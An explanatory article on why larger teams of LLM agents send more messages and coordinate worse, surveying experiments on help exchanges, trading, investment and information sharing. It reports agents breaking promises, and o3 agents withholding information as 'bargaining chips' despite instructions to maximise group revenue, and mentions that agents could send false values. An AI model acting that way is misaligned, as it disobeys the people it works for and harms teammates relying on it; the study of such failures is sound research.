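# Why larger teams of LLM agents send more messages and coordinate worse

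## LLM agents in teams: terms, message counts and measures of coordination

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works on a task in steps. At each step it can call a tool, such as a web search or a computer command, and read the result. Developers now run several agents at once and let them message one another. Adding agents often increases the number of messages without a matching improvement in results. Tasks stay unfinished, requests go unanswered, and agents don't give the help they promised. Other teams do benefit from talking, or talk less as they grow. To tell these cases apart, we need to define some terms and choose carefully what to count.

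### Steps, messages and context

The AI company Anthropic, in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, defines agents as LLMs that use tools in a loop on their own. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop out. At step $t$, agent $i$ has a history $h_{i,t}$, which begins with the description of its task. The model picks an action $\alpha$ on the basis of that history, the environment $E$ returns an observation $o$, and the software appends both to the history:

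$$\alpha_{i,t}=\pi_i(h_{i,t}),\qquad o_{i,t}=E(\alpha_{i,t}),\qquad h_{i,t+1}=h_{i,t}\oplus(\alpha_{i,t},o_{i,t})$$

The agent's only information about its task is this history and any notes it has saved elsewhere. The history has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. When it grows too long, the software cuts or summarises it.

A team of size $n$ consists of $n$ agents that act in the same environment and can affect one another. Many experiments give each agent a turn in every round, while commercial products mostly let the agents run at the same time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an agent sends a message by calling a tool with a recipient and a text. According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, the recipient reads the message between two of its own tool calls, and if it is idle, the software starts a new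 turn for it. The recipient gets only the text, not the sender's history or files, so the message must include any of that context it needs. To reach its whole team, an agent must send one message per recipient, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*.

A message stays in the history unless the software trims it, and the model takes in the history again at every later step. A 200-token message (a token is a word or a piece of one) that arrives at step 10 of 50 is therefore part of the input for about forty steps. Accuracy may also suffer, because models recall a given fact less reliably as the context grows. Anthropic calls this effect context rot and attributes it partly to the design of the models, which must track $k^2$ pairwise relationships among $k$ tokens.

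How much a long history hurts depends on the case. In *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026) had an agent organise up to 20 meetings at once and then asked it to propose new times for one of them. With its full history available, the agent did almost as well as a control that received only the relevant conversation, but at 20 meetings it read 10.5 times as many tokens. When memory was short and the software dropped the oldest messages first, 97 percent of the proposals repeated times that invitees had already rejected, compared with about 11 percent with the full history. In this setting, losing parts of the history harmed the proposals much more than its length did.

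Incoming messages can also keep an agent from sending its own. In *s³* (2026), each agent holds a number that its teammates need. Early in training, 37–42 percent of the agents whose first turn was cut short by a teammate's notification never sent a message, compared with 11–13 percent of the others. The interrupted agents read the messages they had received, spent their later turns on the inbox and guessed the missing numbers in their final answers. Agents that think longest before acting are the most likely to be interrupted, so part of this gap may come from their slow start rather than the interruption.

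### Own objectives and the four steps of help

The teams at issue have a particular shape. Each agent has its own objective, a task or payoff that belongs to it alone, and each can spend some of its steps on helping the others. An agent with $T$ steps divides them as

$$T = w + h + m,$$

where $w$ is its own work, $h$ is help for teammates and $m$ is the reading and writing of messages.

When agents fully share a goal, they all have the same payoff, so spending one step to save a teammate two also benefits the helper. In a pure conflict of interest, one agent's gain is another's loss, so agents have no reason to help each other. Separate objectives fall between the two. Helping uses up the helper's steps and brings it no direct benefit, but all the agents can benefit if they trade favours. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents need information that others hold, and the sender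 neither loses nor earns anything by sharing it. Every agent has instructions to maximise the whole group's revenue. An agent that withholds information therefore cannot be saving effort for its own tasks.

Private goals do not always make a team worse. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents in a simulated physical setting keep track of what their partners know, contains cooperative tasks and tasks that add private goals to the common one. On its hard set, the model Kimi-K2.5 scored higher with private goals than without them, possibly because a private incentive gives an agent a clearer plan. The kind of failure changed with private goals, as some agents pursued the private goal at the common one's expense and others disclosed it so early that their partners could block it.

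A help exchange has four steps: a request, an answer or promise, the delivery of the help, and its use by the agent that asked. Suppose coding agent A needs a test account that only agent B can create. A asks for the account, B replies that it will set one up, B creates it and sends the login, and A uses the login to run its tests. An exchange that stops before the last step is a stalled exchange, and the log looks different depending on which step it stopped at.

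If A never asks, the log may show only the consequences, such as A trying an invented login or abandoning the task after starting it. The guessed numbers in *s³* are another example. *EnactToM* found that in 4 of 40 cases, agents wasted scarce messages by sending them to the wrong recipient, to one they could not reach, or with trivial content.

If B does not answer, the log doesn't show whether B ignored the message, forgot it or never read it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists ignoring and forgetting messages among the ways communication between agents breaks down, along with a tendency to make up details that an ambiguous message leaves open.

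Failed delivery is harder to spot because the conversation looks fine. B has made a commitment, a statement that it will do something, which A may rely on, so A stops looking for another way. A reader has to check B's actions to notice that none of them creates an account. Conversely, Anthropic warns that teammates in Claude Code sometimes finish a task without marking it as completed, which holds up every task that depends on it.

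Finally, A can receive the login but fail to use it. Sreedhar's forgetful meeting organiser received the invitees' replies but still proposed the times they had rejected.

### Why messages can outgrow the team

A team of $n$ agents contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Four agents form 6 pairs and sixteen form 120, so quadrupling the team multiplies the number of pairs by twenty. If every agent sends one message to every other agent, each pair exchanges two messages. Going from four agents to sixteen then raises the total from 12 messages to 240, and the number each agent has to read from 3 to 15.

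In a peer-to-peer team, agents message one another directly and none is in charge, so all these channels are open. A team that sends everything through a leader needs only one channel per member. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, take this contrast from the theory of computer networks, where the number of channels grows in the worst case with $n^2$ in the first arrangement and with $n$ in the second.

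The number of possible pairs in a team limits who can talk to whom, but it does not predict how many messages the agents will send. In *COOP²* (2026), six agents exchanged nearly twice as many messages as three in most settings with a leader or a chain. Messages therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, although the possible pairs rose from 3 to 15. Small teams can also send many messages. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), one student's agent and one professor's agent exchanged over a hundred messages per run to arrange a single meeting, because they kept sending pleasantries and acknowledgments after they had booked it.

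The expectation that larger teams have more trouble working together is much older than LLMs. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks divided the added burden of communication in software projects into training, which grows in proportion to the number of workers, and intercommunication, which grows as $n(n-1)/2$ if each part of the task must be coordinated separately with each other part. He argued that workers and months are interchangeable only for work that requires no communication, such as picking cotton. This led to Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks introduced the law as an outrageous oversimplification, and his argument concerns people who join a project already under way, whom experienced staff must train while the work is divided up again. Mieczkowski and colleagues start a new team at each size, so their experiments bear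 on the burden of communication but do not test Brooks's law.

Social psychology supplied a way to measure the shortfall. In 1972 Ivan Steiner compared what a group achieves with what its resources and the demands of its task would allow, and called the difference process loss. Steiner was a pessimist on this point: on the account in *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks*, groups can hardly ever reach their potential. A 1975 formula by Hackman and Morris, which Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck use in *Group Performance and Leadership* (2012), leaves room for the opposite result:

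$$\text{actual performance} = \text{potential} - \text{process losses} + \text{process gains}$$

A group's potential performance depends on the task. It is the sum of what members can pull alone when they pull a weight together, the best member's result when the group must settle on one solution, and the slowest member's speed when a roped party climbs a mountain. As a group grows, its potential can therefore rise steadily, level off or fall, even if its members coordinate perfectly. Coordination losses then reduce performance below that potential. In Ringelmann's experiments on physical tasks, published in 1913, the average weight pulled per person fell as groups grew, and later work attributed most of that loss to people not pulling at the same moment.

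### Measures that disagree

Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck use a hypothetical example to show how much the baseline matters. If individuals pull 100 kg on average and groups of four pull 105 kg, the group outperforms the average individual but reaches only about a quarter of its potential.

In a similar invented example, each agent has ten rounds to finish five tasks of its own and needs some help from its teammates. The baseline is a coordinator, a single agent that does the whole team's work.

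| Measure | Team of 4 | Team of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output (tasks completed) | 16 of 20 | 24 of 40 |
| Output per agent | 4 | 3 |
| Share of the best possible result | 80% | 60% |
| Tasks the coordinator completes | 20 | 24 |
| Team's output relative to the coordinator's | 80% | 100% |
| Messages sent | 40 | 240 |
| Message rate (messages per agent per round) | 1 | 3 |
| Messages per completed task | 2.5 | 10 |
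| Requests answered | 8 of 10 | 36 of 40 |
| Requests that led to help delivered and used | 7 of 10 | 16 of 40 |

Total output rises by half, but each new agent brings its own ten rounds, so total output can rise even when the agents interfere with one another. Output per agent corrects for the added rounds, and it falls by a quarter. A different correction would be needed if the agents shared a fixed budget. Kim and colleagues cap the total number of steps for teams and single agents alike, which leaves each member of a larger team with fewer steps, so a drop in output per agent would not be surprising.

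The comparison with the coordinator shows the opposite trend. The larger team has caught up only because the coordinator ran out of time with 40 tasks to do. Such a ratio can improve because the baseline got worse, so the two underlying numbers should always be reported with it.

The share of the best possible result is the most informative of these measures where someone can work out what the best possible result is. Forty tasks are the right ceiling in the example only if eight agents could really finish them all in ten rounds. When part of the work has to happen in sequence, the ceiling is lower. Mieczkowski and colleagues use Amdahl's law, a formula from computing: if a fraction $p$ of the work can run in parallel, $s$ workers can speed up the whole by at most

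$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and 16 agents this comes to 6.4. A team of 16 that works six times as fast as one agent has therefore reached 94 percent of the speedup the task allows, though its speedup per agent is only 0.375. Speedup also doesn't measure token use. When Mieczkowski and colleagues let teams of one to five agents divide coding tasks among themselves, token use rose with team size but speedup did not.

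Even on a single task with a single score, discussion can look helpful or harmful depending on whether the group is compared with its average member or its best one. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents work on a logic puzzle, first individually and then in discussion. In mixed groups where two of the three agents ran on the model gpt-oss-20b, discussion raised the average member's score in 59.9 percent of 900 runs. In 36.4 percent of the runs, the group scored lower than its best member had alone. The corresponding figures for human groups were 63.8 and 47.8 percent. Skipping the discussion and using the best member's answer would therefore often have given a higher score, if that member could have been identified beforehand.

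The message rate describes how busy the agents are, while messages per completed task describes how much communication each result takes. Messages per completed task can rise while the message rate stays flat, because the team completes fewer tasks. Both measures also depend on what counts as one message. An announcement to a team of 16 is one message if the system has a broadcast channel and 15 if it does not, though the agents read the same amount either way. Kim and colleagues count messages per reasoning turn, which matches the message rate only where each agent takes exactly one such turn per round.

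The share of requests answered is probably the easiest of these measures to misread. In the example, it rises from 80 to 90 percent while the share of requests that end in help delivered and used falls from 70 to 40 percent. A promise counts as an answer and takes little effort to write. Separating the two figures requires matching each promise with what the agent did afterwards, which a log of messages alone does not record.

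## When each agent has its own task and can also help others

When each agent has its own task, a larger team has more agents that need help, but also more that could give it. Two projects vary the number of agents under these conditions. In one, teams of two to ten agents can look up facts for each other, at some loss to the helper. In the other, groups of six to ten trade goods and groups of three to nine invest money. Most of the tests that isolate why an agent helps, for example by changing how much the helper loses, use only pairs.

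### A game in which helping costs the helper

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns an economic theory by Bengt Holmström into a text game for LLM agents. According to the theory, a team member who follows its own interest puts in too little effort when that effort burdens it, mostly benefits someone else and is hard for the others to observe.

The agents form a ring. Each has a case with several options, and each option has a visible value. One option is unsafe, but the agent can't see which. It has to end up with the most valuable safe option. An episode has four steps:

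1. Each agent reads its own case.
2. It either answers a question of its own for a reward, or pays to look up the unsafe option in the next agent's case.
3. If it looked up the fact, it can post a warning on a board that everyone reads.
4. Every agent makes its final choice.

In the main version, the unsafe option is always the one with the highest visible value. The agents don't know this, so an agent that gets no warning and takes the highest value is wrong every time.

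A correct answer to its own question earns an agent 0.35 points, and a correct final choice earns it 0.15. If every agent on the team chooses correctly, each gets another 0.50. A lookup costs 0.10. With equal shares, agent $i$'s payoff is

$$U_i = 0.35\,L_i + 0.15\,F_i + 0.50\,T - 0.10\,Q_i,$$

where $L_i$ is 1 if the agent answered its own question correctly, $F_i$ is 1 if its final choice was right, $T$ is 1 if the whole team chose correctly and $Q_i$ is 1 if the agent looked up a fact. Otherwise they are 0. If everyone helps, everyone gets 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55 points. If nobody helps, everyone gets 0.35. The advantage of helping all round is the same for two agents as for ten.

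A single agent faces a different calculation. Helping costs it 0.45 points, the price of the lookup plus the reward it gives up. It gains the 0.50 only if all the other agents do their part too. Suppose each of them does so with probability $q$, independently of the rest. Helping then pays the helper when

$$0.50\,q^{\,n-1} > 0.45, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q^{\,n-1} > 0.9.$$

The agent needs to be more than 90 percent sure of its partner in a pair, but about 98.8 percent sure of each of the other nine agents in a team of ten.

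Malenfant ran the game with four models at every team size from two to ten, with 45 episodes per size. In the table, the first number is the percentage of agents that looked up the fact for their teammate, and the second is the percentage of episodes in which the whole team chose correctly.

| Model | 2 agents | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 87 | 96 / 69 |
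| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90 / 78 | 74 / 31 | 38 / 2 | 15 / 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 48 / 18 | 33 / 2 | 27 / 0 | 18 / 0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 37 / 16 | 46 / 13 | 41 / 0 | 44 / 0 |

Opus behaved most like an agent that makes the calculation above. As the team grew, it switched from helping to answering its own question. The share of agents that answered their own question correctly rose from 10 percent in pairs to 85 percent in teams of ten. Its outputs always had the required format, so it probably wasn't confused about the rules. The total amount of help barely changed. An average of 1.8 agents per episode received and used a correct warning in pairs and 1.5 in teams of ten, and the average never rose above 2.7 for the team sizes in between.

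In the larger teams, partial help was also worse than none. Putting the reported rates into the payoff formula gives Opus agents an average of about 0.47 points in pairs, 0.21 in teams of six and 0.31 in teams of ten. If all the agents ignored each other, they would get 0.35. In teams of six, nearly half the agents still spent points on lookups, but no team earned the team reward because at least one agent chose wrongly in every episode.

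Sol's agents kept helping. Their team success fell mainly because all ten agents had to choose correctly, and ten independent choices that are each 96 percent accurate are all correct only 66.5 percent of the time. By the calculation above, helping was no longer in an agent's own interest. An agent needed all nine teammates to help in 90 percent of episodes, but if each helped 96 percent of the time, all nine would help in only about 69 percent. Sol's agents either expected more help than that or were pursuing something other than their own points.

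For the other two models, team success alone is a poor guide to how willing agents were to help. Nemotron's agents helped about as often in large teams as in small ones, but their success fell to zero because errors compound quickly when accuracy is only moderate. Muse's agents helped less in larger teams, but the share of their outputs in the required format also fell, from 44 to 13 percent, so unwillingness explains at most part of the drop. All four models did worse in larger teams, but a growing preference for its own task is clearly the main reason only for Opus.

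Some help exchanges stalled after the helper had already made the effort. In pairs, the model Fable 5 looked up a fact on 27 percent of its opportunities, but only 2 percent of opportunities ended with the teammate using a correct warning. For the small open model Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 78 and 9 percent. Agents in this game can't ask for help or promise it, so unanswered requests and broken promises never arise. The experiment also doesn't count messages, so it can explain why agents in larger teams stop helping but not why they would send more messages.

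### Trading shapes in groups of six to ten

An agent can benefit from helping another. In Shape Factory, one of the tasks that *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapted from experiments on human groups, agents help each other by trading. Each agent can make one speciality shape for $15 and any other shape for $40. Its orders, which pay $60 each, are always for shapes outside its speciality. It can make those shapes itself or buy them from a specialist at an agreed price between $15 and $100. Any price between $15 and $40 leaves both sides better off than if the buyer had made the shape.

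A session lasts 15 minutes. The software prompts each agent every ten seconds, and a shape takes 30 seconds to make. Groups of six, eight and ten agents work with three, four and five kinds of shape, so each shape always has two specialists. (The main text of *CollabSim* puts the smallest group at four agents and the appendix at six. The reported completion rates for that group come in sixths, so six is almost certainly right.)

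Chen and colleagues tested four models. No agent running on Llama-4 or Qwen3.6 filled all its orders at any of the three team sizes. The table gives the results for the other two models when the agents' prompts contained the task and a short personality description.

| Measure | Model | 6 agents | 8 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average money at the end | GPT-5.5 | $335 | $392 | $395 |
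| | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | $285 | $346 | $332 |
| Trade offers accepted | GPT-5.5 | 14% | 31% | 24% |
| | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 37% | 56% | 60% |
| Messages per accepted trade | GPT-5.5 | 1.33 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 7.71 | 3.20 | 2.04 |
| Agents that filled all their orders | GPT-5.5 | 33% | 38% | 10% |
| | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 33% | 13% | 10% |

Agents in larger groups ended up with more money, but fewer of them filled all their orders. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bigger market offers more trading partners, while negotiating takes effort away from filling orders. This explanation is reasonable but weakly supported, because each agent has four orders in a group of eight and five in a group of ten, with the same 15 minutes to fill them. An extra order gives an agent another chance to earn $60 but makes it less likely to finish them all, even if it never talks to anyone.

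The message counts suggest that negotiation did not cause the lower completion rates. Between six and ten agents, messages per accepted trade fell for both models, and the agents accepted a larger share of the offers. In the larger groups, GPT-5.5's agents traded by sending formal offers, with almost no conversation. Messages per accepted trade rose somewhat for GPT-5.5, however, in a second version of the experiment, whose prompt added advice from research on human teamwork. The completion rates are also consistent with a single session per setting, since 10 percent of ten agents is one agent. If so, the drop from 38 to 10 percent means that three agents succeeded in one session and one in another.

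The better evidence of strain comes from the agents' understanding of each other. Chen and colleagues had each agent report after every action how it saw the situation, what it thought the others were trying to do and what it planned to do next. They then used a language model to turn the answers into lists of numbers and measured how similar these were. In Shape Factory, the answers grew less similar as groups grew, except with GPT-5.5, where similarity stayed stable. Across all settings of the task, agents agreed slightly more about the state of the game (0.88 on a scale where 1 means identical) than about what their partners wanted (0.86).

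Answers can be less similar even when agents understand each other. Ten agents with five kinds of shape and five orders each have more varied situations than six agents with three kinds of shape, so accurate descriptions of those situations should differ more. Telling whether the differences come from misunderstanding would require checking each agent's account of its teammates against what those teammates planned.

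The logs of one ten-agent session show how coordination can break down. As the deadline approached, agent J described the team as "active but fragmented." Agent I stopped trading and made five different kinds of shape itself, saying this would save money. Each shape cost it $40 to make, compared with $15 for a specialist, so it would save money only if sellers were asking more than $40. But a late trade can fall through, and an agent left without the shape loses a $60 order, so with little time left, making everything itself may well have been agent I's safest choice.

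When agent I leaves the market, other agents are also worse off, because the specialists lose a customer and the remaining buyers have one fewer seller. If they leave too, the group ends up as ten separate workshops, which is roughly how Chen and colleagues describe this session. They chose it as an illustration and don't report how many sessions went the same way.

### Agreeing not to cooperate

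In another CollabSim task, DayTrader, the agents' answers became more similar as groups got larger, but cooperation did not improve. Three, six or nine agents invest money over 30 rounds. A private investment doubles, and the investor keeps it all. Money in the group pool triples, and all the agents share it equally. After every fifth round the agents can talk, and each message goes to everyone.

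If all of them invest in the pool, each gets back three dollars for every dollar, compared with two from private investment. But a single agent that puts a dollar into the pool of a group of $n$ gets back only

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

dollars from it. That is $1.00 in a group of three, $0.50 in a group of six and $0.33 in a group of nine. The loss compared with a private investment grows from $1.00 to $1.67 per dollar. From the second round on, the highest earner of each round also gets a $90 bonus, which makes contributing to the pool even less attractive.

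The agents were instructed to maximise their own money, and most invested privately. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5, Claude and Qwen3.6 put almost nothing into the pool at any group size. Llama-4 made about 61 percent of its investments in the pool in groups of three, 64 percent in groups of six and none in groups of nine. In one failed session, an agent noted that the others had confirmed they too were investing privately, because the guaranteed doubling was too reliable to risk. The agents had learned each other's intentions from the messages, and this knowledge made private investment the safer choice. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in the logs of larger groups, where agents converged on private investment so that others could not exploit them.

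Agreement between agents is therefore a poor measure of coordination when their interests conflict. DayTrader also doesn't isolate the difficulty of coordinating nine agents, because each agent gets back less of what it contributes to the pool as the group grows. To isolate that difficulty, an experiment would have to increase the pool's multiplier with the size of the group, so that each contributor's own return stayed the same.

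For all four models, each agent sent fewer messages over the session in groups of nine than in groups of three. The number fell from 7.3 to 5.8 for Claude and from 13.7 to 4.4 for GPT-5.5. But each agent had more to read, because every message went to the whole group. A Claude agent received about 15 messages from others in a group of three and 46 in a group of nine.

Claude was an exception when its prompt included the added advice on teamwork. It put 83 percent of its investments into the pool in groups of three and 64 percent in groups of nine. Agents in the groups of nine finished with an average of $15,005, compared with $3,252 under the plain prompt. The same advice had little effect on GPT-5.5, and Llama-4's cooperation under it fell from 83 percent in groups of three to 13 percent in groups of nine. Whether nine agents cooperated in this task depended heavily on the model and the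 prompt.

### What makes an agent help more or less

An agent can help more than is best for its own payoff but less than is best for the group's. Malenfant measured this gap in pairs of agents by varying how many points an agent loses for each lookup. Given the game's payoffs, an agent that cares only about its own payoff and whose partner helps should stop helping once a lookup loses it more than 0.15 points. Mutual help remains better for the pair up to a loss of 0.30 points per lookup.

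At a price of 0.20, where a selfish agent would never help and a fully group-minded one always would, Opus helped 53 percent of the time. At 0.30, Sol still helped 70 percent of the time, Opus 46 percent and Muse 8 percent. At 0.40, where helping leaves the pair worse off, Sol helped 4 percent of the time and Opus 13 percent. Sol and Opus seem to weigh the group's gain against their own loss, while helping more than a selfish agent would. Fable 5 helped only 6 percent of the time at a price of 0.15, far less often than would be best for the pair.

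Fable behaved almost the opposite way in a second test. Malenfant replaced the partner with a script, so that the team always succeeded if the helper did the lookup and always failed if it refused. The prompt stated the reward for each choice. By changing the helper's share of the team reward, Malenfant could make helping leave the helper better or worse off without changing its value to the team. When helping left the helper worse off, Sol and Nemotron never helped in 1,395 decisions each. Opus helped 46 percent of the time, Muse 70 percent and Fable 98 percent.

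When asked separately which choice had the higher payoff, all five models were right at least 99.7 percent of the time, so miscalculation doesn't explain the generosity. Fable's agents typically acknowledged that helping would slightly lower their own payoff, but said they put the teammate's safety first. Opus and Muse sometimes gave similar reasons. These reasons fit the choices, though stated reasons are weak evidence about what drives a model.

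Fable helped in almost every decision in the scripted test but in only 27 percent of cases in the ordinary game at the standard price, probably because the result of refusing is more certain in the scripted test. There, an agent can see that its refusal alone will lead the teammate to an unsafe choice. In the ordinary game, the help may go to waste and the harm is less obvious. If this is right, larger teams would discourage help even from well-meaning agents, since each has less reason to think that its own contribution decides the outcome. This remains a guess, because Malenfant ran the scripted test only with two agents and did not include Fable in the tests of team size. The word "unsafe" may also have made the models more generous than they would be with a more ordinary favour, such as finding a file for a colleague.

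Agents also do fewer favours when they have less time. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), pairs of agents had separate tasks and no shared reward. The rate of favours fell from 86 percent to 43 percent to zero as the helper's turns dropped from 15 to 8 to 4, then returned to 87 percent when agents were explicitly instructed to help. Agents probably put their own task first and do favours with the turns they have left. The recovery suggests that this order is a default that an instruction can reverse, rather than a limit on their abilities.

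This matters for larger teams because messages use the same turns. If agents help only with the turns left over from their own tasks, every message that takes a turn to read or answer leaves one fewer for helping. An agent with 15 turns whose own task takes ten has five to spare. If it spends four on messages from teammates, it has one left to do what the messages ask. A larger team could therefore produce more requests and less help, even if no agent became less willing to help. Choudhury and colleagues varied the number of turns but not the number of agents, so their result supports only the first half of this argument.

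Earlier agents sometimes had the opposite priority. In *Your Co-Workers Matter* (2024), Wu, Zhao and colleagues gave pairs of agents separate goals in a simulated world where they build structures from blocks, and the agents tended to put their partner's goal before their own. Those models are long out of date, so the finding is weak evidence about current ones. But it shows that an agent can fail at its own task by helping too much, and a measure of help alone would count that failure as a success.

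Outside these games, too, agents behave differently when helping means giving something up. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), societies of eight agents, with twelve or eighteen in some extensions, were split into groups with arbitrary names. Each agent divided ten points between a peer from its own group and one from another. In one version the giver had no use for the points, and in the other it could keep some for itself. Whether the giver could keep points had a larger effect than any other factor in the experiments. An agent's generosity with points it can't use is therefore a poor predictor of what it will do when it could keep them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found that some models withhold information even when they lose nothing by sharing it.

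Researchers disagree about how far these tendencies are fixed traits of the model. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) placed agents in a social dilemma and found that some models were self-interested and others altruistic. This division held across every variation of the prompt, which suggests a lasting trait. The results from DayTrader and the lookup game make it hard to believe that such traits are fixed in general. Claude's contribution to the pool rose from nothing to 83 percent when Chen and colleagues added advice on teamwork, and Fable went from rarely helping to helping almost always when the consequences became certain. Models clearly differ under the same conditions, but a label such as "altruistic" probably describes how a model behaves in one kind of situation.

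Agents' willingness to talk varies separately from their willingness to help. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gave agents running on 13 models their own tasks and access to a message board, without telling them to use it or giving them any information about other agents. Models that did better when working alone tended to post more, though some models of similar ability posted very different amounts. Posting a message takes far less effort than doing part of a teammate's work, so a team of strong models may fill a message board even when its agents have few turns to spare for helping each other.

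## Sharing information at no cost among ten and twenty agents

In Malenfant's lookup game, agents had to give up points to help, and several models helped less as the number of points rose. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut built a game in which an agent loses nothing by sending information to a teammate, so a penalty for helping cannot explain a failure to help. They told every agent to maximise the whole group's revenue, then measured how much of the possible work the team completed. They ran the game with ten agents and with twenty.

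### How the game works

The game lasts 20 rounds and contains 100 pieces of information, such as "Q4 sales data" or "Department 3 budget", each with a numerical value. The ten agents start with separate sets of pieces. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task requires four randomly chosen pieces. An agent that holds all four can submit the task, which earns it $10,000 and a new task.

Agents take one turn per round, in random order. On its turn, an agent reads its tasks, its information, its messages, the revenue of every agent and a public directory of which agent holds which piece of information. It then lists any number of actions, which can include requesting pieces, sending pieces, posting to everyone and submitting tasks. It also writes a private note about its strategy, which it can reread in later rounds.

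If agent $i$ submits $C_i$ tasks, its own revenue is

$$R_i = 10{,}000 \times C_i.$$

This formula has no term for sending information. The sender keeps its own copy, and there is no limit on the number of actions, so sending doesn't use up a turn the agent needs for its own tasks. A purely selfish agent would have no reason to share or to withhold. An agent that follows its instructions should always share, because the group's revenue is the sum of all the $R_i$. Agents can also send a false value, which halves the recipient's revenue from the task without reducing the sender's own revenue.

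Although helping costs nothing in the game's currency, the agent still has to find each request among its messages, check whether it holds the requested information, and write out the correct name, value and recipient. This takes little work for one request but considerably more for thirty.

As a ceiling, Yadav and colleagues used a simple program that asks every listed holder for every missing piece, sends whatever others request and submits each task as soon as it can. It requests pieces in one round and submits the task in the next, so each agent finishes two tasks every two rounds:

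$$10 \text{ agents} \times 2 \text{ tasks} \times \frac{20}{2} = 200.$$

The program actually completed 204 tasks on average. As copies spread, agents sometimes already hold everything a new task requires.

### Ten agents

The researchers tested eight models five times each, with all ten agents in a run using the same model. Gemini-2.5-Pro came closest to the ceiling, completing 161.0 tasks, or 79 percent of it. GPT-4.1-mini completed only 11.8, or 6 percent. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent, while o3-mini, a smaller and generally weaker model, reached 50 percent.

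Across the eight models, the number of completed tasks had a correlation of only 0.16 with a rating of general capability based on users' votes between pairs of answers. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the comparison can't establish that capability is irrelevant to cooperation. But the gap between o3 and o3-mini is much larger than the variation between runs, so a more capable model can clearly do worse.

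The o3 teams sent about twice as many messages per run as the Gemini-2.5-Pro teams (roughly 1,000 versus 500) but completed about a fifth as many tasks. They exchanged 29.0 messages per completed task, compared with 3.1 for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

An example history from round 12 shows how messages can pile up without producing anything. Agent 4 needed a piece called "Region 5 market data". It had asked agent 5 for it three times and agent 10 twice, but neither had sent it, even though agent 10 was advertising it on the public channel. Agent 4 had also tried to submit the task without the piece, and the software had rejected the submission. All five requests were stalled exchanges that added to the message count.

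### Asking and delivering, tested separately

A team can underperform because its agents don't ask for the information they need or because they don't deliver what others ask for. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested all missing pieces every round, and the agents had to deliver them. In the other, software delivered every piece an agent requested, and the agents had to make the requests. The agents submitted their own tasks in both versions.

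The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling. The last column gives the percentage of private notes that contain language about withholding, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first.

| Model | Agents ask and deliver | Software asks | Software delivers | Notes about withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 0.0 |
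| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 8.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 0.1 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 0.3 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash is the clearest case of agents that share information but don't ask for it well. Its output nearly tripled when the software made the requests, but didn't improve when the software delivered the information automatically. o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern. They came close to the ceiling when the software delivered the information and stayed below 20 percent when it only made the requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models fail at cooperation, since they can evidently ask for information and submit tasks.

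Unwillingness to help does not explain o3-mini's results well. If its agents were simply unwilling, automatically sending complete and punctual requests should have left output about the same, but output fell by two thirds. The agents still answered 76.5 percent of the requests. The share of tasks they submitted once they held all four pieces also fell, from 95.4 to 60.7 percent, which unwillingness to help others can't explain. Overload seems more likely. The software sent requests to the listed holders every round, and agents that had to sort through all of them may have lost track of both the deliveries and their own tasks. GPT-5-mini's output halved under automated requests, and it too submitted fewer of its finished tasks. Varying the number of requests could test this explanation, but Yadav and colleagues did not do so.

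The evidence that agents were unwilling to share is much stronger for o3. Its output hardly changed when the software made the requests, and its agents wrote about bargaining. One planned to "await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need". Another called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Although the game has no market, o3's notes contained 27 trading terms per thousand words, compared with about one for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

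Yadav and colleagues interpret these notes as deliberate strategy rather than misunderstanding. But an agent that withholds information to "retain" what it needs may believe that it loses whatever it sends. The instructions tell agents to "transfer" requested information, which could encourage this mistake. If o3's agents thought they would lose the pieces they sent, haggling over them would make more sense, though it would still be a poor way to maximise the group's revenue.

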